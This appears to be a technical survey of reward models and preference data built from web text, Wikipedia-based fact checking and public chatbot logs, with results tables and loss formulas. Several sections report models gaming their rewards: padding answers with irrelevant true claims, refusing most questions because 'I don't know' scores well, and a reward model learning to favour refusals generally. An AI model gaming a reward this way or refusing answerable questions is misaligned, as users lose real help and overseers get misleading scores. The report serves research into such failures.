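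When text is cut only between sentences, the reported overall gain is smaller than the gain in every part, which is impossible for an average. The columns probably report each part's best score, reached at different points in training, which would somewhat overstate the gains. Small differences between rows may also be noise. Even before training, the 3-billion-parameter model's score depends on the random starting values of its new last layer. Five starts averaged 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 30%.

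The gains also start from a baseline close to the 25% expected from guessing. After training, the Llama model scored 36.2%, while a Skywork reward model of the same size, also built on Llama but trained on curated pairs, scored 74.7%. The best web-trained model scored 57.0%, fifth among eleven reward models of its size. It was built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, so human supervision contributed to the result, although the preference pairs required none.

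### Best-of-N with and without the penalty

Removing the score penalty lowered the benchmark score by only 1.3 points but did more harm when the reward model was used to choose among answers. Fan and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write up to 32 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and used the reward model to pick one. With the penalty, accuracy rose with the number of answers and then levelled off, for a gain of up to 5.2 points. Without it, the gain peaked at 2.8 points with a small number of answers, and with more answers the picks became worse than random ones.

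This is probably because the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling slightly as the gap between two scores widens, even when the model already ranks the pair correctly. Training can therefore push some scores very high because of a feature that happened to identify real continuations. A larger N makes it more likely that at least one answer has much of this feature, and best-of-N then picks that answer for its extreme score. Four answers to a word problem may include no such answer, but 32 probably include one. RewardBench 2 mostly has four answers per prompt, so it would largely miss this fault.

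Widening the gap between the two scores eventually raises the penalty more than it lowers the rest of the loss. When c = 0.01 and the scores are equally far above and below zero, the total loss is lowest with the scores about 3.4 apart. Shrinking all scores by the same factor wouldn't change which answer comes first, but the quadratic penalty affects outliers most, since a score of 10 adds 25 times as much to the loss as a score of 2.

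The team also tried best-of-N on harder mathematics, on recognising toxic statements, and on instructions that a program can check. The reward models helped little when a 1-billion-parameter model wrote the answers and more when a larger one did. Two Skywork models trained on 26 million curated pairs did better in most settings, but the 7-billion-parameter web-trained model sometimes beat one of them at harder mathematics and at recognising toxic statements.

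### Training a policy

Fan and colleagues then used the 7-billion-parameter reward model for reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt (eight here) and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. As a control, they repeated the reinforcement learning with the same Qwen reward model before it was trained on any preference pairs, when its scoring layer still had random values. The table gives the percentage of problems that two Llama policies solved on GSM8K and on MATH, which is harder.

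| Reward model | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained control | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Web-trained | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The web-trained reward model raised the smaller policy's MATH score by 15.2 points, but the untrained control raised it by 13.1. Fan and colleagues attribute the improvements to the learned reward because their model beat the control in all four columns, but the margins were only 0.7 to 2.1 points, and each figure is the best from five rounds of training.

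Random scores may have improved the policy's math results without teaching it mathematics. Training cut answers off at 512 tokens and a program checked the final result, so the policy might have gained a lot just by learning to finish in time and in the right format. The web-trained model's results are close to Skywork's, but this is weak evidence that it is a good reward model, because the test hardly separates good reward models from bad ones.

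The evidence for web text is stronger when models train on it before curated data, as they do with forum votes in preference model pretraining. The team trained three versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same curated preference pairs. The plain version gained 6.5 points on RewardBench 2, the version already trained on web continuations gained 10.4, and Meta's instruction-tuned version gained 13.1. The gains differed most in safety, where they were 8.1, 24.4 and 22.6 points, in the same order.

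Web text saves little money for a developer who is content with an AI judge's preferences, though it saves more compared with human labels. Fan and colleagues' estimates for having GPT-4o write and judge all the responses in ten common preference datasets total about $5,700 for 850,000 pairs, or less than a cent each.

### Web text as an answer key

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) build preference pairs from user posts. Suppose a post says the best way to cook a steak is in a cast-iron pan. A language model reads the post and writes a question it could answer, such as "What is the best way to cook a steak?" The same model then checks whether the post contains enough to answer the question, and the pipeline discards the post and question if it doesn't. Next, the policy writes several answers without seeing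 the post. The judge model Prometheus reads each answer alongside the post and scores it from 1 to 5, eight times to reduce noise. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response, so an answer that recommends the pan will tend to beat one that recommends the grill. The policy then trains on these pairs with DPO.

The policy generates both responses, so the post itself is never one of them. This avoids the mismatch between human-written training pairs and the policy's own output.

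The team took 60,000 documents from Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models. The documents are only loosely "user-generated", since they include Wikipedia material, computer code and an existing instruction dataset as well as Stack Exchange and ordinary web pages. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded the documents, and the team kept those that scored at least 4 out of 5. The grading made little difference. With 25,600 documents, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 31.3% without a quality filter and 32.2% with only the best-graded documents. Cutting the number of documents to 3,200 lowered the win rate to about 20%.

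AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers. By this measure, the method raised Mistral-7B-Instruct from 17.1% to 35.93%, while the same procedure with UltraFeedback's prompts and no reference text reached 26.6%. The 9.4-point advantage was smaller in other settings: 2.0 points with a less thoroughly trained version of Mistral, 3.0 with a different training objective, and 2.2 with a newer Mistral model.

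Tan and colleagues also varied the parts of the pipeline:

| Prompts | Reference text | Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | none | Prometheus | 26.6% |
| From web text | none | Prometheus | 31.1% |
| From web text | source document | Prometheus | 35.9% |
| From web text | random document | Prometheus | 16.7% |
| From web text, unsuitable ones kept | source document | Prometheus | 28.9% |
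| From web text, written by Claude 3 Sonnet | source document | Prometheus | 35.7% |
| From web text | source document | Skywork | 16.1% |

In the first three rows, the new prompts alone add 4.6 points, and giving the judge a reference adds another 4.8. The team's plot shows that the new prompts resemble AlpacaEval's questions more closely than UltraFeedback's prompts do, so the first gain may partly come from training on questions similar to the test's. The gain from the reference is better evidence that the documents help. Two graduate students also compared pairs of answers, and on the 191 pairs where they agreed with each other, the reference raised the judge's agreement with them from 63% to 69%.

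The method depends heavily on a judge that can use a reference. Skywork, which ranked near the top of RewardBench, made the policy slightly worse. But on UltraFeedback's prompts, the reported score with Skywork is 30.9%, which would cut the web method's lead to five points. All three numbers in that row match those of an unrelated experiment in the same paper, so the score may be a copying error.

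### What the signal can teach

A natural continuation fits the text before it, but it need not be true, helpful or harmless. On a racist page, the chosen continuation is more racism and the rejected one may be a recipe for soup. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, Fan and colleagues' Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when

s(p, r) = log [ P(r | p) / P(r) ] + a term that depends only on p

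where P(r | p) is the probability that text r follows p on the web and P(r) is how common r is overall. The score measures how strongly two texts go together. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a follow-up on images and captions by several of the same researchers, derives a similar formula and points out that an accurate and an inaccurate text on the same topic can get equal scores.

The follow-up also tested mismatched text by training a reward model only to prefer an image's caption to captions of other images. The model reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on a benchmark than before training. Training on pairs made by changing one fact in the real caption, such as the colour of a fence, did improve the benchmark score. Mismatched text worked better for Fan and colleagues, perhaps because two pages of mathematics are harder to tell apart than captions of two unrelated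 pictures.

Using a model's own writing as the rejected text to get harder pairs failed badly. In the follow-up, a reward model trained to prefer human captions to machine-written ones scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%, and it picked captions that mentioned more objects missing from the image. It had apparently learned to recognise the style of a caption's author.

This makes Fan and colleagues' safety gains puzzling. Mathematical web pages contain few refusals, so they can teach a model little about which requests to refuse. Training on them may instead make it easier for the scoring layer to use information already in the language model, which would explain why the largest safety gain came only after training on curated pairs. The 5.4-point gain from web text alone could also have another cause, such as a change in how the model scores short answers. In the follow-up, two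 models trained with the same recipe scored 99.8% and 19% on the same safety test, and the researchers traced the difference to answer length.

Tan and colleagues' safety results are mixed. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, their model scored 72.0%, against 71.9% before training and 70.4% after training with UltraFeedback's prompts. Adding 1,000 unsafe answers to the documents lowered the score only to 71.5%. But on a test of written replies, graded from 1 to 5, safety fell from 3.75 to 3.20, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 52.3% to 42.8%. The web text may not have caused the drop in safety, since training with UltraFeedback's prompts also lowered it, to 3.22. The judge's scoring instructions cover helpfulness, accuracy and detail, among other things, but not harm.

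A reference text offers limited protection even against inaccuracy. One of the team's example documents describes a workshop on the future of journalism and ends with the admission that nobody knows how the industry will make money. The chosen response omits that admission and lists precise statistics, attributed to PwC, Pew and Cisco, that do not appear in the document. The rejected response covers similar trends without the numbers. A policy trained on such pairs may learn to cite figures whether or not it has a source for them.

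*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) drops the assumption that the original text is better. An already trained model rewrites the continuation of a document, then judges the original, the rewrite and the policy's own continuations for quality, safety and factual accuracy. This can steer the policy away from imitating a bad page, but the standards now come from the judge and whatever preference data it was trained on.

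## Wikipedia and web search as a check on factual claims

The reverted Wikipedia edits that Askell and colleagues collected mostly teach a model to recognise vandalism. Wikipedia's articles are more useful because they provide evidence of which answer is more accurate. Labels based on this evidence depend on the encyclopedia's content rather than on the preferences of voters or judges.

### Splitting an answer into claims

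Most of these systems follow *FActScore* (2023), an evaluation method that trainers later used as a training signal. A language model first splits the answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist born in Paris in 1955" becomes separate statements of his instrument, birthplace and birth year. A search program then retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact, and another model decides whether the passages support it. The score is the share of facts that the passages support.

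Checking each claim separately can miss errors in how the claims are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that combines facts about different people named Dick Hanley. Each statement is true of one of them, so the paragraph scores 100% even though it doesn't describe any real person.

### Which answer wins?

An answer makes T claims, of which Wikipedia supports S. For example, answer A might make ten claims with eight supported (T = 10, S = 8), while answer B makes three, all supported (T = 3, S = 3).

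| Rule | A (8 of 10) | B (3 of 3) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share, S/T | 0.80 | 1.00 | B |
| Count, S | 8 | 3 | A |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 1 | B |
| Smoothed share, S/(T+1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | B |
| Smoothed share + 0.1 × ln(1+S) | 0.95 | 0.89 | A |

Counting true claims would still rank A above B if A made thirty false claims as well as its eight true ones. The all-or-nothing rule would still rank B higher if 29 of A's 30 claims were true. Adding 1 to the total number of claims avoids dividing by zero when an answer makes none. With that change B is barely ahead, and a modest bonus for detail then puts A in front.

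The result also depends on what counts as a failure. If Wikipedia doesn't mention A's last two claims, they are unsupported but not contradicted. An all-or-nothing rule that penalizes only contradictions would then give both answers a score of 1. None of these rules measures whether the claims answer the question.

### Preference pairs from Wikipedia articles

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made preference pairs by comparing the share of claims in each response that Wikipedia supported. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims, and a small fact-checking model compared them with the relevant Wikipedia article. The ten biographies of each person formed 45 pairs. The team marked the response with the higher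 share in each pair as preferred, dropped ties, and trained the Llama model on the remaining pairs with DPO.

Llama-2's biographies of people outside the training set contained 2.0 unsupported claims and 17.1 supported ones, compared with 5.2 and 12.2 for a version that had only learned to imitate the sampled answers. On medical questions, unsupported claims fell from 6.8 to 3.5 and supported ones rose slightly. So a rule that can favour short answers does not necessarily produce them. The gains were smaller when training started from Meta's chat version of Llama-2, where unsupported claims fell from 6.4 to 4.1 in biographies and from 5.5 to 5.3 in medicine.

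Human checkers confirmed the improvement in Llama-1. They rated its biographies 58% accurate before training and 85% after, while FActScore gave 67% and 92%. The automatic scores were too high, but their 25-point gain was close to the 27-point gain in the human ratings.

Tian and colleagues also tried a method without Wikipedia. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of the most common answer to estimate how likely the claim was to be true. Llama-2's biographies then had as few unsupported claims as with Wikipedia (2.1), but only 11.3 supported ones. For biographies, at least, using Wikipedia mainly added correct detail.

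Training on ordinary preference data may make a model produce more false statements. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), standard DPO raised one small Llama model's rate of false statements from 11% to 15%. *FLAME* (2024) addresses this problem by using factuality scores to build preference pairs for prompts that ask for facts, and an ordinary reward for other prompts.

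### Checking answers during training

Reinforcement learning has to check new answers as the policy writes them, so the check must be fast. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that extracts only verifiable claims and looks for evidence with Google instead of in Wikipedia. By running its steps in parallel, they cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. Their reward is

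reward = S/(T+1) + λ · log(1+S) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The three terms stand for accuracy, detail and relevance. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
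|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| DPO on pairs picked by share | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the most accurate claims would probably be the least popular, because it padded its answers with true statements of little relevance. In an early experiment, a model answered a question about the immigration attorney Leon Wildes with a statement that few details were available, followed by correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term fixed most of this but slightly reduced accuracy. The team's main model doesn't need the detail term and leaves it out, because the smoothed share already favours longer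 answers. Three perfect claims earn 0.75 and thirty earn 0.97.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, argue for an all-or-nothing reward. A verifier compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gives 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Because it doesn't check claims one by one, it is two to four times faster than VeriScore. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of unsupported claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% with a VeriScore reward and 53.4% with DPO. Wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%.

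Helpfulness, measured by AlpacaEval win rate, fell only slightly, from 54.7% to 53.9%, while the VeriScore reward lowered it to 42.2%. The comparison may be unfair to VeriScore, since that version seems to have lacked the relevance term that made a large difference in the Meta experiments.

After training with the all-or-nothing reward, biographies contained 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The reward helps explain why the model kept most of its correct claims. Suppose a model is 99% sure of one claim and 50% sure of another. Leaving out the doubtful claim doubles the chance of a full reward, while leaving out the safe one raises it by about 1%. The penalty for drifting from the starting model is then enough to keep the safe claims in.

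### An attempt to reproduce the gains

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five methods, including FLAME and the Meta reward, and compared them on one 8-billion-parameter Llama model. None was clearly better than the original model, except for a small gain from the Meta reward on one test. Another apparent gain was an artefact of a model giving one-word answers. The comparison didn't include the all-or-nothing reward. It is also a weak test of the Meta method because it used about a tenth of the published training steps and updated only a small set of added weights.

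The team's findings about the scores are harder to dismiss. Around two fifths of long biographies contained true claims that didn't address the prompt. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, one model's answer was a disclaimer that it had no information about him, followed by an explanation of what garden designers do. It scored 0.93 for accuracy. That model was trained without the relevance term, but adding the term made no measurable difference. This conflicts with the Meta results, perhaps because the training run was so short, or because a bonus of at most 0.1 is too small when padding can earn nine times as much.

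### Missing and outdated pages

For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected 7,919 names and topics from real conversations with chatbots. Half had no Wikipedia page, and the 15 models they tested made more errors on that half. Wikipedia is therefore least useful for checking the subjects that models get wrong most often. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing only subjects with a Wikipedia page.

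Web search covers more than Wikipedia. In the untrained model's biographies, Amatya and colleagues found web support for 35% of claims, but support in the subject's own Wikipedia article for only 14%. Changing the source also changed the ranking of the methods. But a single article is a narrow reference. In *HalluLens* (2025), people searched all of Wikipedia for 500 claims and found only 5% impossible to verify. More text can also cause the checker to make mistakes. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), adding search results and linked pages raised smaller models' scores on rare subjects but lowered them on well-known ones.

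Pages also go out of date. *Approaches for Enriching and Improving Textual Knowledge Bases* (2018) notes that Wikipedia has far fewer active editors than registered ones and that articles lag behind events. Checking claims against a frozen copy adds to the delay. FLAME (2024) uses a copy from December 2021, so it would count a correct statement about 2023 as unsupported. Live web search removes this added delay, but the pages it finds can still be out of date.

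A checker can also leave a claim undecided. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) trains one to choose between four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence. A reward that penalizes only contradictions has a similar effect, but it lets a model invent details about an obscure person without penalty, since no page exists to contradict them. Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than three retrieved documents, which reduces this problem but also removes many obscure topics from training.

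### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

FActScore assumes that the facts in its reference don't conflict, as *OpenFActScore* (2025) states. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues tested that assumption on 700 randomly chosen facts from English Wikipedia in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025). Their system, CLAIRE, searched for contradicting passages and flagged 44 facts, of which people confirmed 23. These make up 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%), and the true rate is probably higher because CLAIRE misses some conflicts.

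The team also reports rates by topic, from 5.6% in mathematics to 17.7% in history. The rates it highlights are all above the overall figure, so they may have been calculated from a different base, and the ranking of topics is more reliable than the numbers. In a larger collection of 331 contradictions, 55% were numerical, and nearly half of those were off by one, often in a date. Other errors are larger, such as a table that dates the title of Duke of Châtellerault 23 years too early.

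These conflicts carry over into tests built on Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported also have evidence against them elsewhere in Wikipedia. Language editions also disagree with each other because separate groups of editors write them (Cappa, Kong et al., 2025, *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables*).

If the reward is the share of claims that pass the check, one bad page makes an answer lose credit for one claim, whereas an all-or-nothing reward could be lost entirely. If 3.3% of true claims are contradicted somewhere, about 29% of answers with ten true claims contain at least one such claim and so face that risk. The actual loss would be smaller, since the search has to find the wrong passage and the verifier has to accept it.

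Cleaning up Wikipedia automatically isn't yet practical. CLAIRE scored 75.1% at telling contradicted facts from consistent ones, on a scale where guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. It works better as an aid to editors. Eight experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it than with their usual tools.

### Evidence that the checker misses

A true claim looks false if the search doesn't find the right passage or the model misreads it. In HalluLens, the automatic verdict matched the human one for 76.8% of claims, and in some of the mismatches, people found evidence in Wikipedia that the search had missed.

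VeriScore also often misreads the evidence it retrieves. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims using the retrieved evidence. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Failed searches cause further wrong rejections that these figures don't count. A model trained on these verdicts loses reward for many true statements, probably most often for unusual ones.

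Wrongly accepted claims are rarer but may do lasting harm. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that once training had rewarded a false claim, later versions of the model kept it. They also became less likely to choose "none of the above". A penalty for drifting from the starting model hardly helped.

One remedy is to train the checker to search the open web in several steps, as *OpenFC* (2026) does, with a small reward for avoiding needless searches. *FARCA* (2026) instead reduces a verdict's influence on training when the verification looks unreliable.

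*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a small program instead of a checking model. The program extracts the subject and object of each sentence and counts how often their words appear close together in Wikipedia. Among 700 sentences that the team checked by hand, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. Each sentence receives a reward between −0.2 and +0.1, and a correct final answer receives a separate reward. Accuracy rose for all six models on all five question-answering benchmarks, and training took less than a fifth as long as with the fastest competing method.

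The count ignores how subject and object are related, so "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris" and "Yo-Yo Ma died in Paris" get the same reward. In a test of one model's reasoning, the share of supported claims rose only from 83.7% to 85.0%. The separate reward for correct answers may therefore account for much of the improvement in answers.

### Models that learn to say less

Under the all-or-nothing reward, "I don't know" always earns the maximum of 1 because it contradicts nothing. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the model from refusing every question. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set that penalty too low, the model wrote short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty solved the problem. Their trained model still declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, but its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When told to guess, it did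 as well as before training, so training hadn't erased its knowledge of the answers.

KnowRL, another of the methods that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being correct scores 3p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. On 500 hard questions, the published model refused 93%, up from 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because it excludes refusals.

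For DPO, both Chen teams used only pairs of responses similar in length, so that the model couldn't learn that shorter is better. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses omissions by rewarding the policy for including facts from a checklist. The checklist contains only verified facts that the original model could already state, so the policy isn't penalized for omitting facts the original model didn't know.

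## Released preference datasets and public chat logs

Developers who don't want to build their own labelling pipeline can download existing comparisons. The table shows where the main public collections come from. ShareGPT and WildChat, which appear in it several times, are logs of conversations with chatbots. ShareGPT's users chose to publish theirs, while WildChat's users shared theirs in return for free access to OpenAI's GPT models.

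| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Judge | Size | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Anthropic models | The same crowdworkers | About 169,000 pairs | UltraRM reward model |
| UltraFeedback | Six public prompt sets | 17 models | GPT-4 | 64,000 prompts, 256,000 responses | Zephyr-7B |
| HelpSteer2 | Mostly ShareGPT | Mostly Nvidia models | Paid annotators | About 10,000 pairs | Nvidia reward models |
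| HelpSteer3-Preference | ShareGPT, WildChat | Various open models | Paid annotators | About 40,000 pairs | Nvidia reward models |
| LMArena votes | The site's users | Two anonymous chatbots | The same users | About 140,000 votes in a 2025 release | Tests of reward models |
| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | 21 models | The same people | About 8,000 conversations | Research on disagreement |
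| Community Alignment | Mostly annotators in five countries | A model prompted to vary its answers | The same annotators | Almost 200,000 comparisons | Research on disagreement |
| Tulu 3 mixture (8B version) | Public sets, including UltraFeedback and WildChat | Many models, including Tulu | GPT-4o | About 273,000 pairs | Tulu 3 8B |
| WildFB (2026) | WildChat users | GPT models | gpt-oss-120b, reading users' replies | 186,000 rated responses | WildReward |

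In four of these datasets, the person who asked the question also judges the answers. HelpSteer's annotators rate answers to other people's questions, and an OpenAI model judges the answers in UltraFeedback and the Tulu 3 mixture. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training on UltraFeedback as distillation from stronger models because it involves no human feedback. UltraFeedback was still the best dataset overall in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), where GPT-4's choices seemed to matter more than the strength of the models that wrote the answers.

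Licences differ too. UltraFeedback has the permissive MIT licence, and WildChat's licence requires only attribution. Infinity-Instruct, a prompt collection that WildReward's developers used to train a policy, cannot be used commercially.

### One prompt in UltraFeedback

In *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023), one ShareGPT prompt asks for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered it. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and rated each one from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for each rating.

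For following instructions, GPT-4 gave Falcon-40B's answer a 3, its own a 4, and those from Llama-2-70B and UltraLM-13B a 5 each. It marked its own answer down for lack of detail, although that answer recommends a meal with healthy fats and mentions a possible effect on sleep. Both answers that got a 5 are longer.

Four answers to a prompt allow six comparisons. Cui and colleagues count 340,025 pairs, close to the maximum of about 384,000, and the missing ones are presumably ties. The version used to train Zephyr-7B keeps only one pair per prompt. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the chosen response is the answer with the highest overall score, and the rejected response is picked at random from the other three. If Llama's vitamin D answer scored highest, the rejected one might be Falcon's thin reply, which makes an easy pair,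 or UltraLM's, which GPT-4 rated just as high for following the instruction.

GPT-4 can stand in for a human annotator about as well as another person can. On 400 comparisons that allowed ties, it agreed with individual student annotators 59.7% of the time, while the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. But its ratings also show particular preferences. In one example on the Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page, models were asked to describe a personal experience of being on stage. A response that invented a racing heart and bright lights scored 5, while one that first pointed out that an AI has no such experiences scored 3.

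Reducing four ratings to one label also hides the trade-offs the judge made. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the label on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs, but a scorer trained on safety data agreed on 45.2%.

### The score error

The overall score in the Zephyr version comes from a separate step in which GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer, ending with a score from 1 to 10. In 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the chosen responses by this score and found some with a 10 but a scathing critique. It soon found hundreds more, reported the bug, and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

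Many of these answers have a score of 10 but should have had a 1. This is about the worst error possible for a rule that picks the highest score, because a very bad response with a false 10 beats nearly everything else and becomes the chosen response.

The UltraFeedback team corrected the release in December 2023. It checked all 2,628 answers with an overall score of 10 against their separate ratings. It changed the overall score to 1 for answers whose ratings averaged 2 or less, kept the 10 for those averaging above 4, and had a model rescore the rest from the original critiques. Argilla had meanwhile built its own version from the separate ratings and used it to train a model called Notus.

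Those ratings may be the better choice anyway. Cui and colleagues' reward model averaged 71.0% on four sets of human preferences when trained on those ratings and 69.9% when trained on the overall score. The researchers attribute the gain to the ratings' finer detail and to GPT-4 seeing all four answers at once, though the faulty scores may have contributed.

### Turning replies into labels

Chatbot users also judge answers without being asked, for instance by writing "I asked for Python, not C++". In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on this kind of feedback from WildChat. In a sample of 10,000 user replies, about 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

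The team used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to sort the replies into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement (such as an enthusiastic follow-up question) and explicit satisfaction. The team then relabelled a neutral exchange as positive if it closely resembled one within two turns that had drawn a positive reply. This added about 12,310 examples. The team also corrected 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. Finally, it discarded the remaining neutral replies and numbered the other four levels from 1 to 4.

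These labels partly reflect a model's judgment as well as users' reactions. Complaints outnumbered praise 17 to 1 in the first sample, but only about 2.4 to 1 in the finished dataset, judging from how much the 12,310 examples enlarged its positive part. A broader definition of "positive" explains some of the change. But the labelling instructions also let gpt-oss-120b judge the answer itself when a user's reply is unclear, and mark it as positive if it is good or rejected if it is poor. Peng and colleagues don't report how many labels were assigned this way.

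### Ordinal regression

WildFB has one rated answer per prompt, so there are no pairs for a Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model instead answers three yes-or-no questions about each response: is its label y above 1, above 2, and above 3? Training minimises

loss = −Σₖ [ 1(y > k) · log P(y > k) + 1(y ≤ k) · log(1 − P(y > k)) ], for k = 1, 2, 3

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score is the expected label:

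score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. When the true label is 3, the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log 0.9, or about 0.72. Most of the loss comes from the 0.6 probability that the response deserved more than a 2.

WildReward's loss doesn't assume that the four levels are equally far apart, although its final score spaces them evenly. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, its scores are meant to be comparable across prompts. On 948 held-out WildChat responses, WildReward separated liked from disliked answers better than conventional reward models did, though it had the advantage of training on the same kind of data.

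### WildReward's results

The table compares the 8-billion-parameter WildReward with ArmoRM and with the best score on each test among eight conventional reward models, some of which have 70 billion parameters.

| Test | WildReward | ArmoRM | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 90.4 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 80.4 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 71.5 | 80.0 |
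| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 55.8 | 62.8 |
| Chatbot users' votes (PPE) | 62.5 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
| Answers with a known solution (PPE) | 65.6 | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 59.7 | 70.2 |

WildReward's best result is on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can ignore length and style. Peng and colleagues attribute this to users complaining about long answers that are wrong. That is plausible, but WildReward's base model, Qwen3, is also newer than those of most of its rivals, and the team didn't train Qwen3 on ordinary preference pairs for comparison.

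The score on chatbot users' votes is disappointing because the model was trained on chatbot users' reactions. WorldPM's model of similar size scored about as well after training on Stack Exchange votes.

More users helped. With the amount of data held constant, reward models trained on replies from ten times as many people were consistently better.

Adding the 572 corrected refusals, about 0.3% of the data, raised the rate at which the 4-billion-parameter version preferred a justified refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless prompt fell from 97.0% to 72.0%, so it had partly learned to favor refusals whether or not they were justified.

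The team also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 20,000 prompts. When the policy kept writing new answers for WildReward to rank, its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, its Arena Hard score from 55.7 to 63.5, and its GSM8K score from 83.6 to 87.9. The average reached 60.4 when ArmoRM ranked the answers instead. Using pairs made once, before training began, raised it only to 58.6. These are good results for a reward model built without conventional preference pairs, but the team didn't try reinforcement learning, which gives a policy more opportunity to exploit a reward model's faults.

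### Users who don't react

Most users don't say whether they liked an answer, and those who do aren't a random sample. Suppose 90 of 100 users like an answer and 10 dislike it. If two of the 90 say thanks and five of the 10 complain, the log will contain more complaints than thanks, even though most users liked the answer.

This matters more because people complain about some subjects more often than others. A programmer finds out within seconds that code doesn't run, while someone given a plausible but wrong answer about pensions may thank the chatbot and leave. A reward model can therefore learn which subjects attract complaints. Comparing two answers to the same prompt would cancel much of this effect, but WildReward gives each answer an absolute score, so the effect remains.

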